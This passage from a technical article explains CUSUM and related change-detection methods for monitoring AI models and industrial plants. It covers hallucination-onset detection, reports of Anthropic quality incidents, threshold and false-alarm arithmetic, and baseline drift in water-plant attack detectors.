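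In an image experiment with gradually increasing noise, the average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

Much of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment, because 200 good steps dilute the bad ones that follow. A CUSUM would discard most of that good record. The corrected estimate is available at every step, so a designer could accumulate it in a CUSUM instead, but this would lose the guarantee against ever raising a false alarm.

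### Monitoring without labels

Inputs are available immediately and for every case. A monitor can track simple features such as patients' ages, or embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent texts or images. The signal is the distance between recent inputs and the baseline. It would respond quickly to covariate shift, even if the model still predicted well, but not at all to pure concept drift. It can also miss a single unreadable scan among thousands of normal ones, and Guan and colleagues warn that one such scan can be enough to cause a confident and harmful mistake.

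The model's outputs are just as easy to obtain. Guan and colleagues suggest tracking the model's confidence, how often it predicts each class, and how stable its predictions are. A flu model that predicts infection three times as often as last week may be malfunctioning, or there may be an outbreak. Changes in outputs and distances between inputs are therefore better for deciding which cases people should label next than for deciding whether a model has failed.

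For written answers, a judge model can read the question and the answer and return a quality score within seconds. This score is the closest equivalent to a plant's next sensor reading, but it is itself a prediction, so it stays high if the judge and the monitored model make the same mistake. The judge can also change when its provider updates it. The correction that Zhang and colleagues use offers some protection, since it uses a small sample of human verdicts to estimate how far off the judge's scores are.

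### Signals within a single answer

So far, each item in the monitored sequence has been a whole prediction. A language model also produces a sequence within each answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a monitor might stop it as soon as it starts to invent things. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) treated the first invented token as the change and measured the detection delay in tokens. Of the 2,700 test answers, 943 included at least one passage that human annotators had marked as a hallucination. Every detector used the same 33 features of each token, such as the probability the model had given it. Itkin set each detector to average one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

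| Detector | Delay in tokens, for onsets caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM that assumes normally distributed features | about 41 | not given |
| Linear score, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, limit on its output | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The recurrent network with a CUSUM had the shortest delay on the onsets it caught, but it caught the fewest. Itkin therefore also computed a delay that counts each miss as the number of tokens left in the answer. This delay was between 56 and 66 tokens. Hallucinated passages in the data average about 11 tokens, so many alarms would come after the passage had ended. One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a loose limit, because answers average about 120 tokens and a detector would therefore raise roughly one false alarm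 for every faithful answer. To limit false alarms to one faithful answer in a hundred, a detector would need a per-token rate about a hundred times lower, and would presumably miss more onsets.

Most of the gain in speed came from a better score for each token. Replacing the linear score with the decision trees saved 12.9 tokens, and accumulating the trees' scores in a CUSUM saved another 4.5. The further gain from the recurrent network was within the noise. The CUSUM in the first row of the table used a poor model of the features and did worse than a linear score with no accumulation.

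A result from the statistician Gary Lorden helps to explain this. For long false-alarm intervals, the shortest possible average delay is about

ln(false-alarm interval) / D,

where D measures how strongly one observation distinguishes the changed state from the normal one. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 for the 33 features, which gives ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. Any single score keeps only part of that information. The network's score kept 0.78, for which the same formula gives 5.9 tokens. The observed delay was about twice that, partly because the formula assumes independent observations and successive scores were strongly correlated.

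Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change how much information they keep, and retuning the training objective did not help either. One reason is that hallucinated tokens differ from faithful ones more in the spread of their features than in the average. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the average misses most of this difference.

Token probabilities are a convenient signal because the model already computes them, but *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) shows why the obvious way of using them fails. At each step, the monitor takes the logarithm of the chosen token's probability and subtracts the value expected from the model's own distribution. Unlike a plant residual, which compares a prediction with a measurement from outside the model, this difference compares a token with the distribution the model drew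 it from. It therefore averages zero whether the text is true or false. If the model gets stuck repeating a phrase, it gives each next token a probability near 1, so the difference stays close to zero.

A monitor that summed these differences raised an alarm in 63% of healthy artificial token sequences but only 42% of those with a confident loop. The researchers replaced the signal with a score that combines repeated phrases with sudden rises in uncertainty, and accumulated it in a variant of CUSUM. This caught every loop and raised no false alarms, but they had constructed the healthy and looping sequences to differ in exactly the features the score measures.

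The new signal performed much worse on real answers to 100 school mathematics problems. With a guessed baseline of 0.15, the detector raised an alarm on 93–95% of answers, because the signal averaged 0.23 even on healthy answers. The researchers then raised the baseline to 0.41, so that 90% of the tokens in healthy answers fell below it. For the compressed version of the model, 38% of answers failed. The detector raised an alarm on 46% of these failures and about a fifth of the good answers, so 61% of its alarms were on failed answers.

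Loops were unexpectedly rare in these answers. More often, the model never finished. In the compressed version, 49% of wrong answers reached the length limit, compared with 6% of right ones. A token count might have been a better signal than repetition.

### Quality losses that a provider's tests missed

Providers of language models can also give a model the same test questions repeatedly. This needs no new labels, and it rules out changes in users' questions as the reason for a change in the answers. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed its answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later, though some of those changes may be ordinary randomness.

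Two episodes at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how much such tests can miss. In the first, three faults in its serving systems overlapped in August and September 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), one sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. The third, a compiler error, affected a fourth model for almost two weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, lists it as resolved on 17 September.

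Users had noticed the problem, but Anthropic's evaluations had not detected it. Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that scores only the final result does not penalize an answer that went wrong and then recovered, even if the user had to wait longer for it. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which limits the signals a provider can draw from real use.

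Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, accepting a slight loss of quality that its tests had shown. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected. The company had misjudged what users wanted more than it had failed to measure the change in quality.

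The tests did not catch the problems with the other two changes. From 26 March, a bug made the tool discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. An evaluation that starts each task in a new session cannot trigger such a bug. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. The company says users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems, though it had at first struggled to tell those reports from normal variation in feedback.

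A drop of this size is slow to detect even with perfect labels. Suppose a system normally solves 70% of its tasks, and a CUSUM tuned to a three-point drop gives one false alarm per 10,000 tasks. By Siegmund's approximation, it needs about 1,070 scored tasks to detect the drop. A CUSUM tuned to a 15-point drop, with the same false-alarm interval, needs about 100 to detect a drop of that size.

A large fault that affects only part of the traffic looks small in the average. If success falls by 15 points on 16% of requests, the overall rate falls by only 2.4 points. Separate totals for each hardware platform and software version would show the full 15-point drop if the fault is confined to one of them, much as GeCo's separate totals for each sensor help to locate an attack. But each additional total adds false alarms, so the thresholds have to rise as the number of totals grows.

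## Setting the allowance and the threshold

After choosing a signal, the designer sets the allowance according to the smallest lasting change the monitor should catch, and then sets the threshold according to the rate of false alarms its users can tolerate.

### From a shift to a threshold

The designer first chooses the smallest shift worth detecting, measured in standard deviations of the signal, and sets the allowance to half of it. Suppose a model's daily accuracy normally has a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the hospital would want to act on a lasting fall of two points. That shift is one standard deviation, so the allowance is 0.5 standard deviations.

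Bourazas explains the half by comparing two bell curves, one centred on the normal mean and one on the shifted mean, which cross midway between the means. A value beyond the crossing point is more likely after the shift than before it, so it should raise the total, and a value short of that point should lower the total. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no detector with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM for the shift CUSUM targets.

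Next, the designer chooses a false-alarm interval and looks for the threshold that produces it. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give Siegmund's approximation for a one-sided chart as

average run length = (e^(−2Db) + 2Db − 1) / (2D²), with b = h + 1.166.

D is the shift in the mean minus the allowance k, and h is the threshold. If D is zero, the average run length is b². The 1.166 corrects for the fact that the total moves in jumps and usually lands past the threshold.

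The same formula gives both averages. For an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, b is 5.166. If nothing has changed, D is −0.5 and the average time between false alarms is (e^5.166 − 5.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 338 observations. After a rise of one standard deviation, D is +0.5 and the average delay is (e^−5.166 + 5.166 − 1)/0.5, or 8.3 observations.

The false-alarm interval grows exponentially with the threshold, but the detection delay grows only linearly. At this allowance, raising the threshold by one multiplies the interval by almost three and adds two observations to the delay. A higher threshold can therefore make false alarms much rarer with little added delay, as long as the formula's assumptions hold.

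The right length for the interval depends on costs. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay's cost model includes the costs of searching for a nonexistent fault, of poor output until someone finds a real fault, and of taking measurements. As a simple version of the trade-off, suppose a hospital checks its AI model once a day, each false alarm costs $2,000 in staff time, and a fault that shifts the signal by one standard deviation occurs once a year and costs $1,000 for every day it goes unnoticed.

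| Threshold | Days between false alarms | Delay in days | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | $12,500 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 | $10,500 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | $11,100 |
| 6 | 2,573 | 12.3 | $12,600 |

A threshold of 4 costs the least here. The best threshold would be higher if investigations cost more, and lower if faults were more frequent or more harmful.

The real shift will rarely match the one the designer assumed. The next table compares three allowances, using thresholds from Bourazas that each give a false-alarm interval of 1,000 observations. The delays come from Siegmund's approximation.

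| Allowance | Threshold | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.59 | 31 | 12.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.07 | 39 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 83 | 14.7 | 3.3 |

Each allowance is fastest at detecting the shift it targets, but setting the allowance too high can delay detection much more than setting it too low. The lowest allowance takes two extra observations to detect the largest shift, while the highest takes 52 extra observations to detect the smallest. This favours a low allowance when the size of the shift is uncertain, although a low allowance leaves less room for error in the baseline mean.

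### Time, and the number of charts

The false-alarm interval is counted in observations, so its length in time depends on how often data arrive. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the interval of 938 observations is 16 minutes for a plant sensor that reports every second, 39 days for an hourly figure, and more than two and a half years for a daily one. Settings copied from a hospital's daily chart would therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful on a water plant sensor that reports every second.

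The interval is also only an average, and individual waits vary widely because, while nothing changes, the chance of a false alarm is about the same at every observation after the first few. A chart updated daily, with an average interval of 938 days, still has roughly a one-in-three chance of a false alarm in its first year.

Each additional chart shortens the interval further. For a two-sided chart, Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay add the rates of its two halves:

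1/interval = 1/interval of the upward chart + 1/interval of the downward chart.

A two-sided chart keeps two one-sided totals. Each gives a false alarm every 938 observations on average, so the chart gives one every 469. If each of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators had its own two-sided chart with the same settings, and the charts were independent, the 102 one-sided totals would produce a false alarm about every nine observations, or more than six a minute at one reading a second.

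Raising the threshold fixes this, and in theory it adds little delay. To restore the interval between false alarms to 938 observations for the whole set of charts, each one-sided total needs an interval of about 96,000, which requires a threshold of 9.6. The delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation then rises from 10 observations to about 20. Even the standard that Ahmed and colleagues proposed for a city-scale plant, less than one false alarm in six months, would need a threshold of only about 19, which would give a delay of 39 seconds.

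GeCo raised a false alarm about every 31 hours on SWaT, which falls far short of that standard. The formula covers only false alarms caused by random noise around a correct baseline. Over six months, most false alarms would probably come from normal behaviour that the baseline does not contain, and raising the threshold slightly does little to prevent those.

The same arithmetic applies to a model monitored with a separate total for each patient group. Twenty daily charts that detect only falls in accuracy, each giving a false alarm about every 938 days, would together give one about every 47 days. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 restores the original interval but lengthens the detection delay from 10 days to 16.

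### Absolute and squared residuals

Siegmund's approximation applies to signed residuals. When a plant detector accumulates absolute values, the allowance must exceed their average during normal operation. For normally distributed residuals, that average is 0.80 standard deviations. With the usual allowance of 0.5, the total rises by an average of about 0.3 per observation and passes a threshold of 5 after about 17 observations, even though nothing has changed.

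If the residual's mean rises by one standard deviation, its average absolute value rises only from 0.80 to 1.17, so an allowance midway between the two would be about 0.98. A single total of absolute values covers both directions, but the change is smaller relative to the noise, so detection takes longer.

Murguia and Ruths combine all of a plant's sensors into a single total. At each step they compute

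z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where r is the list of residuals from m sensors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the normal spread of each residual and the correlations between them. If the sensors are independent, z is simply the sum of the squared standardised residuals. It averages m in normal operation, and Murguia and Ruths prove that the total stays bounded if the allowance is larger than m. With 25 sensors, even an allowance of 20 would make the total climb by five at every step.

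How far to set the allowance above m is a matter of judgment. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) notes that detection is tightest when the allowance is close to m. But Murguia and Ruths warn that, with an allowance that close, a small error in describing normal residuals can make the total grow without limit. For example, if the true variances of 25 sensors are 5% larger than the baseline implies, z averages 26.25, so an allowance of 26 is too small.

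A single total avoids 102 separate chances of a false alarm, but it makes a change in one sensor harder to detect. With 25 independent sensors, a shift of one standard deviation in one of them raises the mean of z from 25 to 26, while the standard deviation of z is about 7. Separate totals are better for detecting a fault in a single device.

The squares follow a skewed chi-squared distribution, so Murguia and Ruths use a numerical method to find the threshold. They divide the range from zero to the threshold into small intervals and calculate the probability that the next value of z moves the total from each interval to every other one, or past the threshold. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Matrix algebra then gives the average number of steps from zero to an alarm. If that average is shorter than the designer wants,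 the designer raises the threshold and repeats the calculation until the two agree. Finer intervals make the answer as accurate as needed, provided the residuals are independent and normally distributed.

### Skewed and correlated residuals

Residuals from AI models often violate both of those conditions. In *Distribution-Free Cumulative Sum Control Charts Using Bootstrap-Based Control Limits*, Chatterjee and Qiu (2009) tested the effect of skewness. They set an upward chart to a false-alarm interval of 200 observations, assuming normal data, then ran it on skewed data with the same mean and spread. The actual interval was about 670 observations for one skewed distribution and about 120 for its mirror image. With normal data, it was 202.

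Chatterjee and Qiu address this by setting the thresholds from the normal record. They smooth the recorded values into an estimated distribution, draw artificial sequences from it, run the CUSUM on each sequence, and adjust the thresholds until the simulated interval matches the target. They use a separate threshold for each length of time since the total was last at zero, but a designer could adjust a single threshold in the same way. With a record of 1,000 observations and 30 or more thresholds, the actual intervals for both skewed distributions were between 184 and 207. They report that about 100 recorded observations were enough for satisfactory results.

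A simulation of this kind cannot produce extreme values unlike any in the record. A hundred observations may be enough to set an interval of 200, but they provide little information about events that occur once in a million. This matters for the very high thresholds that a plant with many sensors needs.

Drawing residuals one at a time also destroys any correlation between successive values, so the simulation leaves out the extra false alarms that positive correlation causes. If a better prediction model cannot remove the correlation, the designer can draw blocks of consecutive residuals instead, which preserves most of the correlation in the simulated sequences.

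Some correlation comes from the monitor's design. Many dashboards show a seven-day moving average of accuracy. Successive averages share six days of data, so a CUSUM of them counts the same bad day seven times. Running the CUSUM on the daily figures avoids this. Correlation can also come from users. One person may send a chatbot twenty similar questions in an hour, and the chatbot may get all of them wrong for the same reason. Scoring one randomly chosen answer per conversation reduces this effect.

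### A trial on mammograms

*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of these settings on a medical AI model. The researchers, from the US Food and Drug Administration and several universities, monitored a prize-winning model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. Cancers are rare in screening, so they tracked daily specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that the model correctly marks as negative.

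Each simulated run used 100 examinations a day. For the first 60 days the model received the original images, and its specificity averaged 0.837 with a standard deviation of 0.025. For the next 60 days it received images smoothed with a noise filter, as might happen if a clinic changed its image processing. Specificity rose to 0.876, a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations.

With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a two-sided CUSUM detected the change after 4.1 days on average over 1,000 runs. The estimated false-alarm interval was 990 days. Lowering the threshold to 4 shortened the delay to 3.1 days and the interval to 285 days. With an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 5, the CUSUM produced no false alarms, but the delay rose to 8.9 days.

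The change in this test was an apparent improvement, which only the upward half of the chart could detect. It still warranted an alarm, because a filter that makes the model less likely to flag healthy tissue may also make it miss cancers, and specificity does not measure missed cancers.

The delay is better supported than the false-alarm interval. No run had more than 60 days before the change, so Prathapan and colleagues estimated the interval by dividing the total days observed by the number of false alarms. An interval of 990 days corresponds to about 60 false alarms in the 1,000 runs. Siegmund's approximation gives 469 days for a two-sided chart with these settings. All the runs drew on the same 12,800 patients in random order, so they contained none of the seasonal changes or new equipment that a clinic would see in 990 real days.

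Two other simulations compared ideal data with the output of an actual classifier. The daily figures came from a normal distribution in the first and were the AUC of a small neural network in the second. In both, the average fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chart had an allowance of 0.6 in every case below.

| Daily figures | Threshold | Delay in days | Days between false alarms |
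|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 4 | 26.5 | 404 |
| Normally distributed | 5 | 37.2 | 1,251 |
| Classifier's AUC | 4 | 25.7 | 468 |
| Classifier's AUC | 5 | 39.4 | 474 |

At a threshold of 5, the delays were nearly the same, but false alarms were more than twice as frequent with the classifier as with the ideal data. A designer who relied on the normal distribution would have expected a false alarm about every three and a half years but gotten one every 16 months.

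Skewness alone does not easily explain this, because the higher threshold tripled the false-alarm interval for the normal data but barely changed it for the classifier. The small change suggests that in some of the classifier's runs the average had settled slightly away from the baseline, so the total kept climbing. Whatever the cause, the theory predicted the delay well but not the false-alarm interval. A team can check that interval by running the chart on a long stretch of normal records before relying on the threshold.

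### Thresholds from betting

Some detectors guarantee a minimum false-alarm interval without assuming a normal distribution. The clearest example is the form of CUSUM that adds up logarithms of likelihood ratios, as the calibration chart of Franck and colleagues does. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation after the change divided by its probability before the change. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives a short proof that such a chart with threshold h has a false-alarm interval of more than e^h observations.

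The proof uses the fact that a likelihood ratio averages 1 while nothing has changed. Each time the total leaves zero, it therefore has at most an e^(−h) chance of reaching h before returning. A false alarm thus takes at least e^h attempts on average, and each attempt takes at least one observation. The bound is conservative. For a chart tuned to a shift of one standard deviation in normal data, the log-likelihood ratio is the residual minus 0.5. A threshold of 5 then guarantees an average of at least 148 observations before a false alarm, while Siegmund's approximation gives 938.

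This proof still requires the designer to know the probabilities before the change. E-detectors, a more recent family of methods, need much less. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe them as a game in which an imaginary gambler bets that the data have changed. The gambler receives one new unit of money before each observation and stakes part of the total on it. The gambler's wealth M follows

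M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) (1 + λ r_t), starting from M_0 = 0,

and the detector raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. Here r_t is the return on the bet, which must average zero or less while nothing has changed, and λ is the size of the bet. It must be small enough that no single loss can wipe out the gambler.

For example, suppose a model normally gets 10% of cases wrong. With λ = 2, the return is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for an error and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for a correct answer, so an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct answer by 0.8. After one correct answer, the gambler has 0.8 units. An error then raises this to (1 + 0.8) × 2.8, or about 5.0, and another correct answer lowers it to (1 + 5.0) × 0.8, or about 4.8. At the normal error rate, gains and losses balance on average. If the error rate rises to 28%, the wealth tends to grow by about 14% per case and reaches 1,000 after roughly 50 cases.

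An alarm level of 1/α guarantees an average false-alarm interval of at least 1/α observations, or 1,000 when α is 0.001. While nothing has changed, the bets make no money on average, so the gambler's expected wealth grows by at most the one unit added at each observation. The alarm sounds only when the wealth is at least 1/α, so on average at least 1/α units must have been added by then, which takes at least 1/α observations. This argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

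In this version, called Shiryaev–Roberts, the gambler's wealth is the sum of the stakes, one for each possible starting time of the change. Keeping only the most successful stake gives a CUSUM version. Its logarithm changes with each bet and, if negative, is reset to zero before the next one, as in Page's formula.

The guarantee does require the average return before the change to be known. In the example, this means knowing that the normal error rate is 10% and not 12%. For text and images the requirement is harder still, because the designer may want to follow any of thousands of features, and nobody knows their true averages. Zhou and colleagues replace the true average with one from a calibration sample, a set of observations from before any change:

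return = feature of the new observation − average of that feature over the calibration sample.

The gambler may switch features at every step based on the observations so far, but may not use the calibration sample to choose them. If the choice depended on that sample, the feature's average over it would no longer be a fair estimate.

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the feature. One converts each text or image into an embedding, estimates when the data most likely changed, and trains a simple classifier to tell observations before that time from those after it. Another uses a language model to generate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. A third averages the betting wealth from the first two. They compared these methods with detectors that measured change in one fixed way.

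On restaurant reviews, where the share mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, the detector that used questions from a language model was the fastest of the practical methods and soon found the right question. On bird photographs, where the share of yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% in one test and the share of white crowns rose from 30% to 95% in another, the averaged detector was fastest. Both detectors were faster than a fixed detector that used an embedding to measure the true change as the researchers had described it, which suggests that measuring a change this way is harder than it seems.

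The third test used clinical notes that an AI system drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, and the doctors' edits to them, from 60 days before and after a known model update. The embedding and averaged detectors detected the update fastest, probably because it had changed the whole structure of the notes. The language model's questions took longer to detect it but were more useful to hospital staff. For example, they showed that doctors made fewer edits to remove unnecessary content after the update. Rheumatologists had also reported that the notes were better organised, so the alarm would have signalled an improvement.

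The guarantee in this version is weaker than for a known average because Zhou and colleagues prove it only in the limit of a large calibration sample. In their experiments, 30 observations were enough to keep false alarms at or below the intended rate. This is surprising because an average of 30 independent values typically misses the true mean by about 0.18 standard deviations, and an error of that size would make an ordinary CUSUM less reliable. One possible explanation for the result is that the gambler keeps changing the feature, so the errors do not always push the wealth in the same direction. A team that follows a single feature for months may not get the same protection.

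The calibration sample must also come from the same conditions as the monitored data. If 30 notes from one hospital are used to calibrate the monitor at another, the gambler can profit from the difference between the hospitals, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Repeating a test made for a single use

Many monitoring tools compare each day's inputs with reference data and raise an alarm if the two differ too much, without accumulating evidence across days. Statisticians designed most of these tests to be run once. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run daily, has a false-alarm interval of 20 days even when it works as designed. With separate tests for 14 independent features, the interval falls to about two days.

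Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five common methods raise false alarms on census records with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, every method compared a random batch of the records with the full set, so any alarm was false. Singh repeated the experiment five times and reported the averages.

The worst results came from the population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring. It sorts the values of a feature into ranges, here ten, and computes

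index = sum over the ranges of (p − q) × ln(p/q),

where p is a range's share of the new batch and q is its share of the reference data. By convention, a value above 0.2 signals an important change.

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |

The limit of 0.2 does not depend on the size of the batch. When ten ranges each hold the same share of the reference data, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the number of records in the batch. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the limit, and with 14 features at least one will nearly always exceed it. The false alarms at 100 records are harder to explain by chance, since the average should be only 0.09. Rare values probably contribute, because a range with almost no records in either the reference data or the batch can inflate the index. Singh found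 almost no false alarms with 300 or more records.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did much better, averaging at most 0.4 false-alarm days out of 30 at every batch size. It also detected large shifts in age on up to 90% of days. Maximum mean discrepancy raised nearly as few false alarms but detected almost nothing, so a low false-alarm count alone is not enough reason to choose a method.

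Singh also recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, and concludes that it greatly reduces false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are the same with and without it. The correction is sound in principle for many features tested on one day, but it does not account for the number of days. A designer who wants no more than one false alarm in 1,000 days from 14 independent daily tests must give each test an error rate of about 0.00007. At that level, each test will miss small changes, however long they last, because it does not accumulate evidence from one day to the next.

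## When normal operation drifts away from the baseline: the evidence from plants

A threshold gives the intended false-alarm interval only while normal operation matches the baseline. The next table uses Siegmund's approximation to show how a mismatch affects an upward chart with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. The delay is the time to detect a real rise of one standard deviation.

| True mean minus baseline mean, in standard deviations | Observations between false alarms | Delay in observations |
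|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 38 | 5.7 |
| +0.25 | 142 | 7.3 |
| +0.2 | 198 | 7.8 |
| +0.1 | 415 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 938 | 10.3 |
| −0.1 | 2,260 | 12.3 |
| −0.25 | 9,230 | 17.0 |

An error of 0.1 standard deviations is too small to notice on a plot of the residuals, but it more than halves the false-alarm interval. An error in the other direction makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. A two-sided chart has both more false alarms and slower detection. With an error of 0.25 standard deviations, its false-alarm interval falls from 469 observations to 140, and it still takes 17 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation in the direction that the error hides.

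A CUSUM has this sensitivity because it adds up small deviations, which is also how it finds small attacks. The residuals are the same whether an attacker raises a sensor's readings by a quarter of a standard deviation or an engineer sets the baseline mean a quarter of a standard deviation too low. A limit on single residuals is less sensitive to both. If the baseline mean is off by half a standard deviation, a limit at three standard deviations gives false alarms about 4.6 times as often as it would with the correct mean, while the CUSUM gives them about 25 times as often.

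While the error is smaller than the allowance, the total still tends to fall back to zero, and a higher threshold can restore the false-alarm interval. For an error of 0.25, a threshold of about 8.5 is enough. Once the error exceeds the allowance, the total climbs on average, and a higher threshold only postpones the alarm. With an error of 0.6, the total gains an average of 0.1 per observation, and the alarm comes after about 26 observations if the threshold is 5. Raising the threshold to 20 delays the alarm to about 160 observations, whereas the same threshold would give about three billion observations between false alarms if the baseline were right.

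### Errors from a short baseline

Errors of this size can arise by chance. The mean of n independent observations typically misses the true mean by 1/√n standard deviations, which is 0.1 for 100 observations and 0.2 for 25. About one team in six that uses 100 observations will set the baseline mean at least 0.1 standard deviations too low. That team will get a false alarm at least every 415 observations, instead of every 938 as expected. With 25 observations, about one team in six will get a false alarm at least every 198.

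Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied a CUSUM that would average 100 observations between false alarms if its designer knew the true mean. When they estimated the mean from past data, the actual average interval varied substantially from one baseline to another, even with 1,000 past observations. With that many observations, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.03 standard deviations, which by Siegmund's approximation changes the average interval to about 86 or 116, depending on the direction of the error.

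Gandy and Kvaløy found that correcting the threshold to give the right average interval over all the baselines a team might have drawn slightly increases the number of charts with short intervals. A few baselines give extremely long intervals and pull the average up, so the correction lowers the threshold for every chart. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) makes the related point that an estimated baseline can make early false alarms more likely even when the average interval gets longer.

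Gandy and Kvaløy instead choose a threshold that gives at least the intended interval for a chosen share of baselines, such as 90%. They draw many artificial baselines of the same size from the recorded one. For each, they compare the threshold calculated from it with the threshold it would need if the recorded data described normal operation exactly. They use the differences to set how much margin to add. In their simulations, the margin lengthened the detection delay only modestly.

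The error matters less when monitoring is brief. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) tests a chart for short production runs, with a target interval of 30 samples. A baseline of 25 samples, each with five measurements, gave actual intervals of roughly 24 to 31 samples. The paper recommends a baseline of at least 100 samples when the interval has to be guaranteed.

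A monitor can also work without a baseline mean. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes a method for monitoring a sequence of successes and failures. After each new observation, the method splits the sequence at every possible point and tests whether failures are more common after the split than before it. In simulations, it performed about as well as a CUSUM that was given the failure rates before and after the change. But it reports any lasting increase in failures, including one with a harmless cause.

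For a plant that records every second, chance errors in the estimated mean are a minor problem. SWaT has nearly half a million normal residuals per sensor. Even if only one in a thousand counted as independent, the typical error would be below 0.05 standard deviations. The greater danger is that the plant changes after the recording ends, and a longer record of the same week would not help with that.

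### A baseline that failed within days

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with five detectors on three datasets. Besides SWaT, they used WADI, a water-distribution testbed built by the same university, and HAI, a testbed that connects real control equipment to a simulation. They reused each detector's residuals and changed only the baseline and the alarm rule, so the prediction models could not have caused differences between the results.

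Of the five detectors, GeCo uses fitted equations and the other four use neural networks. GDN and FuSAGNet learn which sensors depend on one another, TranAD reconstructs the readings with a transformer, and NSIBF combines a network with a filter that updates its estimate of the plant's state after each reading.

For every reading, the researchers computed what they call residual energy,

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ),

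where r is the list of residuals, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in the normal training data. Apart from the factor of one half and the subtraction of the mean, this is the quantity that Murguia and Ruths accumulate. With p residuals and a correct baseline, the energy averages p/2.

They then set a limit at the 99th percentile of the energies in the training data. If the baseline had still been valid during the test period, about 1% of normal readings would have exceeded the limit. On SWaT, the share was between 78.3% and 80.3% for the four neural networks and 1.3% for GeCo. The networks also flagged 93–95% of attack readings, but an operator can't use a limit that flags about four in five normal readings.

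Over the four-day test period, the energy of GDN's residuals on normal readings rose to about 10,000 times the expected level, as if the residuals had become 100 times as large. The formula's use of the covariance matrix may explain part of this rise, because it magnifies any change in a combination of sensors that barely varied during training. When Shi and colleagues ignored correlations between sensors, NSIBF's typical energy on SWaT fell from 62.5 times the expected level to 8.7 times. On WADI, the energy of GDN's normal residuals jumped in a single step, and on HAI it stayed close to its training level.

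The measurements do not show what changed in the plant or why GeCo's baseline held. One plausible reason is that GeCo predicts each reading from the one just before it. If a sensor settles at a new level, the prediction moves there too, and most of the shift cancels out of the residual. The choice of residual can therefore matter as much as the length of the record.

### When updating the baseline helped

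Re-estimating the baseline from recent data can correct for drift, but that data may contain an attack. Shi and colleagues therefore looked for a way to tell when an update is worth the risk. Their screen, which needs no labels, divides the test recording into one-hour blocks and takes the median energy in each. It then takes the median of those medians and divides it by p/2. Using medians keeps brief spikes from dominating the result.

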